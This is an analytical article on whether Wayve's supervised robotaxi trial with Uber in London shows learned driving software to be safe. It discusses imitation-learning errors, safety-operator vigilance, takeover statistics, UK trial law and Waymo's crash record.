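Wayve launched a larger version, GAIA-3, in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, and Wayve trained it on ten times as much data, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). Wayve says early studies found that simulated tests closely matched results on real roads. This is the right thing to measure, but the announcement gives no figures for how close the match was, either overall or in dangerous scenes. Wayve and Warwick's manufacturing group are working on a government-funded project to validate such tests.

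Russell and colleagues mainly measured whether GAIA-2's video resembled real video, moved realistically and put other road users in the right places. These measurements don't establish that a pedestrian in the video would behave like a real one. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it is an open question how far realistic video leads to better planning. Russell and colleagues also acknowledge occasional inconsistencies, particularly in long or complex scenes, and complex scenes are common in central London.

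The simulator and the driving system may also share blind spots. GAIA-2 can produce variations on a real event from a summary made by one of Wayve's own driving models. If that summary omits a temporary road sign, the variations may never properly test how the system responds to it. The recordings also contain little evidence of how Londoners will treat cars that they know will stop for them. Old footage of human drivers is unlikely to show anyone behaving like Wolmar's pranksters, who stand in front of robotaxis for fun.

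### How small errors compound

The main technical objection to learning by imitation is that a network trained to copy good drivers mostly learns about the situations they get into. If it steers slightly too far to the left, the car is in a position that is less common in the training data, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong and may take the car somewhere even less familiar.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows how bad the problem can get. If a journey involves T decisions, and ε is the network's chance of making a mistake at each one while it is in situations the human driver would also meet, the worst case is that the network never recovers from its first mistake. That mistake can happen at any of the T decisions and spoil up to T of them, so the expected number of bad decisions can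 be as high as about εT².

Corrective training lowers this limit to about εT. The network does some of the driving, and an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains, the method adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the network on the full set. After enough rounds, the training data includes the network's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

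Consider a 20-minute ride with ten decisions a second, which makes T equal to 12,000. If ε is one in a million, the limits are:

| Training | Limit | Bad decisions per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | εT² | 144 |
| Corrective training | εT | 0.012 |

The figure of 144 is an upper limit on the average number of bad decisions per ride, and most rides would have none. The chance of making at least one mistake in 12,000 decisions is about 1.2 per cent, so almost 99 rides in 100 would be free of mistakes. In the worst case, every decision after a ride's first mistake is also bad. That mistake comes halfway through on average, so the average across all rides would be about 72 bad decisions, half the formula's limit.

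The figure of 0.012, or one bad decision in about 83 rides, also assumes that ε is just as low in the situations that the network's own driving leads to, which may be harder than those a human driver meets. The full formula multiplies εT by the number of bad decisions that each slip adds, which the example sets at one. If each slip led to two seconds of poor driving before the car recovered, the limit would rise to 0.24 per ride. If the car could not recover, corrective training would lose most of its advantage.

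Above all, the error rate is invented, since Wayve has not published one, and a bad decision does not necessarily cause a crash. The formulas are more useful for showing which factors matter. Wayve does not appear to rely on imitation alone, because it looks for its system's weak points and retrains on them. The objection is therefore a good argument for collecting many corrected miles in London before removing the operators, but it does not show that learned driving cannot work.

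### Wrong cues, rare events and missing reasons

A network trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cue. People brake at a zebra crossing because somebody is crossing, but the car in front usually brakes too. A network could learn to copy the car in front and still match most of the recordings, then fail when it reaches a crossing first. A passenger would find this hard to rule out. During Dickmann's ride in Leonberg, the Mach-E slowed for a family before the crossing was fully in view, matching the car ahead. He saw this as anticipation, and it may have been, but the Mach-E could also have been copying that car.

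Wayve's main defence against misleading shortcuts is to train its software on driving from many countries and vehicles. A coincidence that holds in London may not hold in Tokyo or Stuttgart, which makes it a less reliable shortcut. Engineers could also test for a shortcut more directly by using a world model to remove the car in front from a scene and checking whether the software still brakes for the family. This would be strong evidence about that cue, but engineers can only test the cues they think of.

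Wayve argues that its learned system can handle rare events better than a pre-programmed one. Kendall says every drive includes something new, and gives the example of a road worker unrolling something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing, which nobody would have written a rule for. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, told Shirouzu that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system becomes "brittle" in such cases, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Kendall says Wayve's cars have learned to do this too, slowing down in fog and edging forward at blind turns.

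This is a fair criticism of hand-written rules, but it does not show that a learned system will do better. The software can become cautious in a strange situation only if it detects that the situation is strange, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shirouzu that Wayve's approach is one of several that might succeed. He expects safe driverless operation across the United States to take at least another decade and most likely require innovations.

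The third difficulty is explaining the car's decisions afterwards. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His doubts carry some weight because Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's software and so has good reason to want it to work.

Kendall replies that engineers can't trace the behaviour of any complex intelligent machine to a single line of code, and that they now have good tools for studying networks. One of Wayve's own tools is LINGO-1, a language model that can answer questions about the car's driving, which Fortune (2023) described at its launch. Talking to a car may reassure passengers, but its explanation of why it braked could be plausible but wrong.

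This is the least complete of Wayve's replies. Investigators can replay the sensor data and planned path after an incident, and change one detail in simulation to see whether the result changes. But they also need to know whether the fault will happen again, and whether retraining has fixed it without creating another. Dickmann, who has worked on safety cases for conventional systems, expects this to be the hardest issue in getting end-to-end systems approved in Europe.

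### Waymo has moved closer

Waymo now uses end-to-end AI, as Wayve does, so the competition in London is no longer between a learned system and a rule-based one. Waymo also has a generative world model, which it says it uses to rehearse rare and complex situations before its cars meet them on the road (Waymo, 2026).

The companies still differ on what to add to the learned part. Waymo keeps HD maps and hand-written rules, and told Shirouzu that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Wayve thinks such additions make a system more expensive and harder to adapt. Khastgir, the Warwick professor, expects end-to-end systems to reach the market faster. Although his university group is Wayve's partner in validating simulated tests, he told Shirouzu, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

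Waymo has one clear advantage in this argument, because its system already carries passengers with nobody at the wheel and Wayve's commercial service in London does not yet do so. But Waymo's record may owe as much to its sensors, remote staff or long experience as to its maps and rules, so it does not prove that Wayve needs to copy the maps and rules.

### Does Wayve map London?

Curry (2026), in *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push*, reported in June that Wayve was "currently mapping the city" with dozens of cars carrying radar, lidar and cameras. Wayve and Uber say in their launch statements that the system works "without relying on traditional HD maps or hand-coded rules". These accounts seem at first to contradict each other.

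Curry most likely used "mapping" loosely. Companies send cars with sensors around the same streets whether they are making an HD map or collecting training data, and a bystander could not tell which they were doing. An HD map is a stored description of the street that a car uses when it returns, whereas training data changes the values in the network, and the car does not look up the recordings when it drives there again.

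Wayve's cars still need some kind of ordinary navigation map to plan a route. The word "traditional" also does not rule out other map data. The software does not need an HD map of London, but Wayve has trained it on the city's roads since 2018. The network therefore already contains some knowledge of London, which makes the city a poor test of how it would perform somewhere unfamiliar.

### What London demands

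London's roads are difficult to drive on. The Irish Times describes bus lanes that appear and disappear, successive roundabouts, and narrow streets where drivers going in opposite directions must work out who goes first. Pedestrians may also cross almost anywhere, because Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. McNamara, the cab drivers' leader, says it is "virtually impossible" to drive in London without somebody walking in front of you (Chan, 2026, *Self-driving taxis hit London*).

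Wayve uses the same difficulties to promote its system. According to eNCA's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*, Kaity Fischer, Wayve's head of business development, said London has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Kendall's figure of "more than ten times" for both is compatible with this, but neither statement came with a source or a definition.

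If these figures are totals, the differences are less dramatic than they sound. London has about 11 times as many people as San Francisco, so ten times as many pedestrians and cyclists would be roughly in line with its population. Greater London also covers about 13 times the area, so twenty times the roadworks would mean about one and a half times as many per square kilometre. A car meets only the roadworks and pedestrians on its own route, so figures per mile driven would be much more informative.

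Wayve's approach plausibly has an advantage at roadworks. An HD map can be out of date as soon as workers close a lane, and a car that relies on its sensors instead avoids that problem. But map-based cars have sensors too, and companies can update their maps. Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 cars after several of its robotaxis entered highway construction areas that were closed to traffic. Maps and rules therefore do not solve the problem, though Wayve's software might have made the same mistake.

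Wayve also points to tests in other cities. UDLAP describes a 1.45-million-kilometre "road trip" through 500 cities, many of which were new to the software. In Tokyo, Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan four months after first driving in the city. These tests are good evidence that the system can adapt quickly, but the road trip averaged only 2,900 kilometres per city, and the total distance means little without the number of takeovers or a description of the routes. Adapting quickly to new cities also matters more to Wayve, which wants to sell its software worldwide, than to a passenger in London.

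The rides outsiders have described are encouraging. In Leonberg, Dickmann's car met a delivery van at a tight bend between parked vehicles, slowed early, kept to the right and got through without touching the kerb. His route also included cyclists and children on their way to school. On Chan's three-mile loop in north London, the only rough moment came when the car braked firmly as a traffic light changed. Neither ride fully tested whether the system can handle London. Dickmann had no rain, snow or low sun, conditions he considers critical for a system that depends heavily on cameras.

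Learned driving therefore suits London well enough for ordinary supervised journeys. There is much less evidence that it suits the city better than a system with maps. The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026) reports that Waymo was mapping London's neighbourhoods in March, so Waymo evidently does not see the medieval streets as an obstacle to its own method.

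### The standoff near Tower Bridge

The most revealing London story is Farrelly's account of two self-driving cars stuck face to face near Tower Bridge. Several companies were testing in the city around that time, so the cars may have belonged to one company or two. His account seems to be the only public one, and it would be unfair to count the incident against Wayve without knowing whose cars they were.

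The story is believable, though, because something similar has happened elsewhere. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two Waymo cars repeatedly trying to edge past each other with room for only one. Those cars had Waymo's maps and rules, so an HD map is evidently not enough to prevent a standoff.

Human drivers usually settle who gives way with a wave, a flash of the headlights or a little impatience, and one of them reverses. Two cars running the same software are likely to behave more alike, so both may wait or both may move forward. McNamara complains that autonomous vehicles already tend to hold back until the road is completely clear, and says that in parts of London one would be "sitting there until Christmas Day".

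A company could deal with this by letting its cars communicate or by adding a simple rule about which one reverses, though two rival companies would have to agree on the rule. Wayve could also train on more examples, but recordings of human drivers contain few, if any, meetings between two robotaxis. With only 15 cars on Uber's service, such meetings should be rare. They would become much more common if several companies each put hundreds of cars on London's narrow streets.

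## The safety operator's job and what supervised rides can show

Under the private hire vehicle (PHV) licences that TfL granted, the driver in each Wayve car must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*).

Until August it was uncertain whether TfL would accept a car driven by software as a minicab. In the BBC's *London's driverless revolution*, which appeared in June, TfL cited government guidance that any vehicle with a driver "who is responsible for the driving task" remains eligible for a minicab licence. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, which represents minicab drivers, wanted TfL to halt the trial until someone explained whether the driver or the company would be liable for an accident.

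TfL then licensed the cars for one year. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) reports that experts had checked Wayve's modifications to the Mustangs, such as the six cameras, and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety". This does not show that the software can drive safely alone, because a car can be safe to ride in with a competent person at the wheel even if its software would be unsafe without one.

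TfL also kept powers to monitor the trial and enforce its conditions, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, it can suspend or revoke a minicab licence for any reasonable cause, and immediately if public safety requires it. However, the London Assembly Transport Committee pointed out that TfL has no say over whether companies test self-driving cars on London's roads. If TfL withdrew the minicab licences, Wayve could probably keep driving the same cars on the same streets, but without paying passengers.

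### The trialling code

The cars run under Uber's existing minicab operator licence and the government's code of practice for trials, according to TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL*. The code is guidance, but a court may consider a company's failure to follow it. The law requires only insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. Companies that meet these requirements need no permit to run a trial.

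The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* set out in some detail what the government expected:

- Operators should know the system's limits and practise taking control and handing it back. Ideally they have several years' driving experience.
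- Companies should prevent fatigue, for example by limiting hours, and should consider having a second operator.
- Companies should monitor operators for distraction and inattention.
- The car should record at least ten times a second whether software or a person is in control, and log the time of every takeover.
- Companies should write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the trial is safe, and publish a shortened version.

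That version makes the operator responsible for the car's safe operation in both manual and automated mode, and the organisers always responsible for running the trial safely. The answer to the union's question is therefore that an operator who fails to stop the car could be prosecuted like any other driver, and the companies could also be at fault for poor training, long shifts or a bad safety case.

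BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) is a technical standard for trials with an operator in the car. It covers whether the controls for overriding the software work well enough for a company to count them as a safety measure. Even an attentive operator is no help if the steering wheel resists or the software resumes control too soon.

Uber and Wayve say their operators are trained and licensed by TfL. They do not appear to have said how long the training takes, how long a shift lasts or whether a cabin camera tracks the operator's eyes.

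### A few seconds near Big Ben

For most of a ride, the operator watches the road and mirrors, compares the car's driving with what a good driver would do, and keeps deciding not to intervene. Under the code, operators should act when necessary even if the car gives no warning. They should also keep their gaze where an ordinary driver's would be, so as not to distract other road users.

Some operators keep their hands near the wheel and others rest them in their laps. At 20 miles an hour, a car travels about nine metres every second, so it covers more than four metres if an operator takes half a second to reach the wheel.

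The operator briefly took over near Big Ben during AFP's demonstration ride. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told the agency afterwards, according to Naharnet, "This is exactly why we start with safety operators behind the wheel." That is a reasonable defence of having operators, but neither she nor AFP explained what the car had been about to do. It may have been heading for a collision, or waiting too long at a junction it would have crossed safely a moment later. The operator may also have been extra careful with a journalist in the back.

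### Why watching is harder than driving

Better software makes the safety operator's job duller, but the consequences of a lapse remain just as serious. About ten years before his ride in the Wayve car, the BBC's transport correspondent rode in another self-driving car that failed to recognise a road sweeper and accelerated into it, and the safety driver had to intervene. Nobody supervising a car like that would be tempted to look at a phone. In the Wayve car, the correspondent found that one soon forgets that no human is driving.

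Suppose the software needed a takeover once every 1,000 miles and an operator covered 50 miles per shift. The operator would intervene about once every 20 shifts, or roughly once a month. These figures are invented, but any system good enough to be considered for driverless operation would create a similar problem, because its operator would rarely need to intervene.

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) later showed that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. People missed about 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

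An operator can also look straight at a hazard and still fail to act, and a camera that tracks the operator's eyes would not catch this. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one of the 76 people (28 per cent) hit the object even though they had seen it, because they expected the car to avoid it.

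*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), which pooled 129 studies, found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. A car at 20 miles an hour travels 24 metres in that time. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device. In 2024, the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that people did other things at the wheel more often when using partial automation than when driving themselves.

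Most of these people were ordinary drivers or volunteers, and many of the studies measured how quickly they responded to an alarm while doing something else. London's operators are trained and watching is their job, so an alert operator should respond in considerably less than 2.7 seconds. But if the car gives no alarm, the operator must first notice that something is wrong, which can take longer than moving a hand or foot.

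### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Supervision failed in one of Uber's test cars on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed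 braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency stops.

Vasquez had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before the collision. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and failing to protect against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

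Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a complex system fails, as a car's bodywork absorbs an impact.

The Tempe crash is useful evidence about what to ask of the companies, but not about how the Mustangs drive, because Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and the London cars use Wayve's software. The minicab licence requires a responsible person in the seat, and Uber had one in Tempe too, so it matters whether anyone checks that the person is watching. Both the trialling code and the American findings treat that as the company's job.

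### What the rides can reveal

Siddartha Khastgir thinks the immediate value of this stage "lies in the safety evidence it can generate". He says supervised journeys should show more clearly how automated driving performs around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people (University of Warwick, *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*).

He is probably right about common errors. If the software regularly misjudges bus lanes or brakes too hard at zebra crossings, 15 cars will show it within weeks. The rides can also show where passengers want to stop, whether they fasten their seat belts, how often they open a door into traffic and how many accept a Wayve car when Uber offers one. Wayve's earlier tests without paying passengers could show much less about this.

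The operator's presence still affects how people behave. A passenger who feels ill can ask for help, and a drunk one may behave better with a driver in front. People outside see someone in the driver's seat watching the road and may not realise that software is driving. The rides therefore cannot show how Londoners will treat a car that obviously has no one in the driver's seat, which is Wolmar's worry.

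The most important gap in the data from supervised rides is what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Statisticians call such data censored, because something stopped the observation before the outcome occurred. Medical trials have the same problem when patients leave early, but those patients often leave for reasons unrelated to their health. Operators take over when the situation looks bad, so the missing outcomes are the ones that matter most.

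### Why takeover counts mislead

The obvious measure is the number of miles between takeovers. California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report takeovers, and journalists have used the figures to rank the companies. The measure is attractive because takeovers happen often enough to estimate their rate. At one per 1,000 miles, the London fleet might have about 550 in a year, which would give the rate to within roughly 8 per cent either way.

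Even a precise takeover rate can mislead, because it counts minor and dangerous failures alike. Suppose one company's cars need a takeover every 500 miles, always because they wait too long at junctions. Another company's cars need one every 5,000 miles, half of them because the car is about to hit somebody. The second company has a tenth as many takeovers per mile, but it has one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles and the first has none.

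The number of takeovers also depends on the operator. A nervous operator takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and an operator who misses an error does not take over. A company can lower its count by choosing quiet streets, or by telling operators to wait a little longer before they intervene. A simple target for takeovers would reward operators for hesitating, which is a good reason for TfL not to set one.

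For some takeovers, engineers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator hadn't intervened. They replay the recording up to the moment the operator stepped in, then let the software continue driving. If the simulated car stops in time, the takeover was probably unnecessary. If it hits a cyclist, engineers can estimate the speed of the impact and count the event as a serious failure, even though nobody was hurt. They can also rerun the situation with every new version of the software.

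Simulating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over can reveal contacts that the operator prevented. In 2020, Waymo published an account of more than six million miles of driving in Arizona, most of it supervised. It counted 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects, 29 of which occurred only in simulation.

To replay a takeover in simulation, engineers need a model of how other people would have reacted if the operator had not stepped in. In the recording, the cyclist reacts to a car that the operator has just stopped, so engineers cannot leave her on her recorded path once the simulated car keeps moving. If the model makes her too good at getting out of the way, the software will look safer than it is. It would be sensible to run each takeover many times with different reactions and report the share of runs that end in a collision. Even then, replay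 covers only the failures that operators noticed or that left some other trace in the data.

### How far 15 cars can drive

The number of miles driven limits what the trial can show about serious harm. If all 15 cars each drove 100 miles every day with the software in control, they would cover 547,500 miles in a year (15 × 100 × 365). Repairs, charging and quiet days would probably make the real total lower.

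Even if the fleet has no serious event in all those miles, the true rate might be above zero, because the fleet could have been lucky. If events happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A year in London without a serious event would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than about one event per 182,500 miles.

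Human drivers do far better than that. In 2024, vehicles drove roughly 335 billion miles on Great Britain's roads, and official statistics record 1,602 deaths, 29,467 people killed or seriously injured, and 128,272 casualties of every severity. The table gives the number of event-free miles the London cars would need to show that their rate is below the national one in each category.

| Outcome | National average | Event-free miles needed | Time for 15 cars |
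|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 per 200 million miles | 600 million | 1,100 years |
| Death or serious injury | 1 per 11.4 million miles | 34 million | 62 years |
| Any recorded injury | 1 per 2.6 million miles | 7.8 million | 14 years |

A company would need more than 16,000 cars to cover 600 million miles in a single year at the same daily distance. The table applies only if no deaths occur. One death would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles.

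The comparison is rough. The national figures include motorways, which have fewer injuries per mile than London's streets, so the fleet would need fewer miles for a comparison with London alone. The statistics also count people hurt rather than collisions, and leave out many minor injuries that nobody reports to the police. Even allowing for these differences, 15 cars could not drive enough miles for a useful comparison of deaths.

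A year without an injury would be weak evidence that the service is safe. At the national rate, vehicles covering 547,500 miles would cause about 0.2 recorded injuries, so ordinary drivers would cover that distance without one about four times in five. One injury would not prove much either, particularly if another driver caused it.

More supervised miles cannot separate the software's performance from the operator's. The table treats the car as the thing under test, but a supervised ride tests the software and the operator together. Even 600 million supervised miles without a death could be due to excellent operators. To learn about the software alone, the companies need to examine the takeovers, their causes and the replays, which are useful even if nobody has died.

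### What the companies have published

Very little of this is public. Wayve and Uber's launch notice gives the number of people who had signed up, but not the mileage or the number of takeovers. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public figure for either, and no published safety case specific to the London service. TfL may be receiving more information, since it promised to monitor the cars closely. The rides still had licensed drivers on board at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), so the companies have most of the trial year left to publish something.

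Wayve reasonably worries that newspapers would compare a bare takeover rate with rivals' rates from easier roads. It could avoid most of this problem by publishing miles driven in automated mode, takeovers grouped by cause and severity, and the results of the replays. Until it does, outsiders have to judge the software from demonstration rides and anecdotes.

### Is it autonomous?

The Next Web calls the service "a driver-assistance service with a very sophisticated assistant". Uber's launch notice has "first-ever autonomous rides in the UK" in its headline and "supervised autonomous rides" in the text. City AM's *Uber launches 'autonomous' cabs in London* puts "autonomous" in quotation marks.

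The charge that the service is only driver assistance is right about responsibility. In a car with driver assistance, a human must watch the road and is responsible for what happens, and the same is true of the London operators. Wayve also plans to sell its software to carmakers in a form that the driver must supervise, which strengthens the charge somewhat. If similar software counts as assistance in a private Nissan, passengers may fairly wonder why it is called autonomous in a Mustang robotaxi.

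It is less fair as a description of the driving. The trialling code defines driver-assistance systems as ones that support the driver but do not replace them, and says it was not written for testing such systems. Wayve's cars run under that code because the companies are testing software they intend to drive without help. On an uneventful ride, the software does all the steering, braking and accelerating from pick-up to drop-off. Fischer's phrase to the BBC in June, "a supervised system", is probably the best short description so far.

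From 7 January 2027, companies may not use "autonomous", "self-driving", "driverless" and five related terms to promote vehicles that the government has not authorised as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). Penalties include an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. The ban on "autonomous" applies to descriptions of the whole vehicle or its overall ability, but not to descriptions of a single feature such as emergency braking, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the Department for Transport argues that overselling driver assistance undermines trust in both driver assistance and self-driving technology.

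It is unclear how the marketing restrictions in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* apply to Uber. The Act's ban on eight terms covers the promotion or supply of a road vehicle, and Uber might argue that it is selling a ride. But a broader offence in the Act also covers services. A company commits it by making a commercial communication likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". "Robotaxi" and "AI Driver" are not among the eight terms, so only this broader offence could cover them. A company cannot defend itself by showing that its software drives well, because courts must assume under the Act that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself.

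The trade body techUK supported protecting the terms, but wanted companies to still be able to use them when discussing research and trials. Using them is harder to justify in an advertisement to passengers than in a technical paper. Passengers can tell from "supervised autonomous rides" that someone is watching, but not from "autonomous ride-hailing service", the phrase Popa quotes from Wayve's launch statement. If the Mustangs still lack authorisation in January, the safest course for both companies would be to keep "supervised" and drop "autonomous".

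## Whether the cars would be safe with nobody at the wheel

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. The words "careful and competent" echo older driving law, in which people drive carelessly if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Such a driver is sober, awake, reasonably skilled and looking at the road.

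A careful driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles and crash at a rate of r per mile, and the other 10 per cent of miles are five times as dangerous. The average rate is then 0.9r + 0.1 × 5r, or 1.4r. A careful driver would crash 29 per cent less often than average, so a robotaxi that crashed 20 per cent less often than average would still fall short of the careful-driver standard.

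Official statistics don't separate careful drivers from others, so nobody can look up their crash rate. A company could instead show that its cars crash so much less than the average driver that they must also be safer than careful drivers. It could also test its software and a model of an attentive human in the same simulated emergencies. Waymo did this in 2022 with reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. The modelled driver, who was unimpaired and never looked away from the hazard, avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The set was small, so the difference was only a couple of crashes.

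### Waymo's American record

The strongest evidence that driverless cars can be safe comes from Waymo's service in the United States. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which works out to about 185 injury crashes for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. The gap is larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

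The journalist James O'Malley (2026) is right that autonomous cars have a remarkably good safety record, but he overstates it when he writes, in a July essay for his newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" on the tens of thousands of autonomous journeys people take every day. Waymo's cars have been in 185 crashes with injuries. Waymo counts every injury crash its cars are involved in, so other drivers may have caused many of them.

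Waymo's own researchers calculate the human crash rate that its cars are compared with. In their published method, they divide the crashes police recorded in the areas where the cars operate by the miles people drove there. They also adjust for where the cars drive within each city, because a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. Waymo's own crash data come from reports that American companies must file with the federal regulator, which include crashes the police never hear about. The researchers therefore raise the human figure, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police.

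Without that adjustment, the expected number of human crashes would fall from 1,026 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent.

Human drivers also use older cars, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from its newer vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re examined this in 2024, using liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Unlike Waymo's crash count, liability claims reflect who was responsible. But Waymo took part in the study, so it was not fully independent.

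The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published an independent analysis in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data is much harder to interpret for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

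The two analyses must have counted different things, so the institute's 68 per cent is not a correction of Waymo's 82 per cent. The institute's human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles is close to the 3.8 that Waymo's figures imply for injury crashes alone, even though most crashes injure nobody. In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, which is more important than the exact percentage.

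Cars with a margin this wide are probably safer than careful drivers as well. In the earlier example, the riskiest tenth of miles would have to be about 47 times as dangerous as the rest for a careful driver to match Waymo's 82 per cent, or about 23 times to match the institute's 68 per cent. US federal research found that a driver at the country's usual legal alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one, and a driver at nearly twice the limit about 12 times as likely.

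### Closed roads and recalls

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Fortune reported that one car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

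Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they don't appear in Waymo's count of injury crashes. But a careful and competent driver would not try to get past a police roadblock. A low crash rate therefore isn't enough to show that a car meets the British standard. Regulators also need to know how often it breaks traffic laws, ignores road closures or does something dangerous that would cause a crash if other people didn't react in time.

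The recalls also show that a software fault can affect every robotaxi in a fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. If the company knows how to correct the fault, it can also do so in every car at once.

### What the committee heard

Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. As he was leaving the agency, he had said it could identify "no net positive for the transportation system" (in Broke-Ass Stuart's *What outgoing Muni chief Jeffrey Tumlin really thinks of autonomous vehicles*). That complaint was mainly about how efficiently the streets work, and it could be true even if the cars crash less.

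The hesitation and unexpected manoeuvres that witnesses described can also create dangers that crash counts miss. If a robotaxi stops for no obvious reason, a cyclist may swerve around it into the path of a van, and the incident may not appear in the company's figures because the robotaxi touched nobody. Experts raised the possibility of such indirect effects on 9 June, according to Open Council Network's summary of the hearing, *Transport Committee* (2026). Indirect effects can also be good. Waymo argues that cars keeping to the speed limit would calm the drivers around them, Wright reported in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?*.

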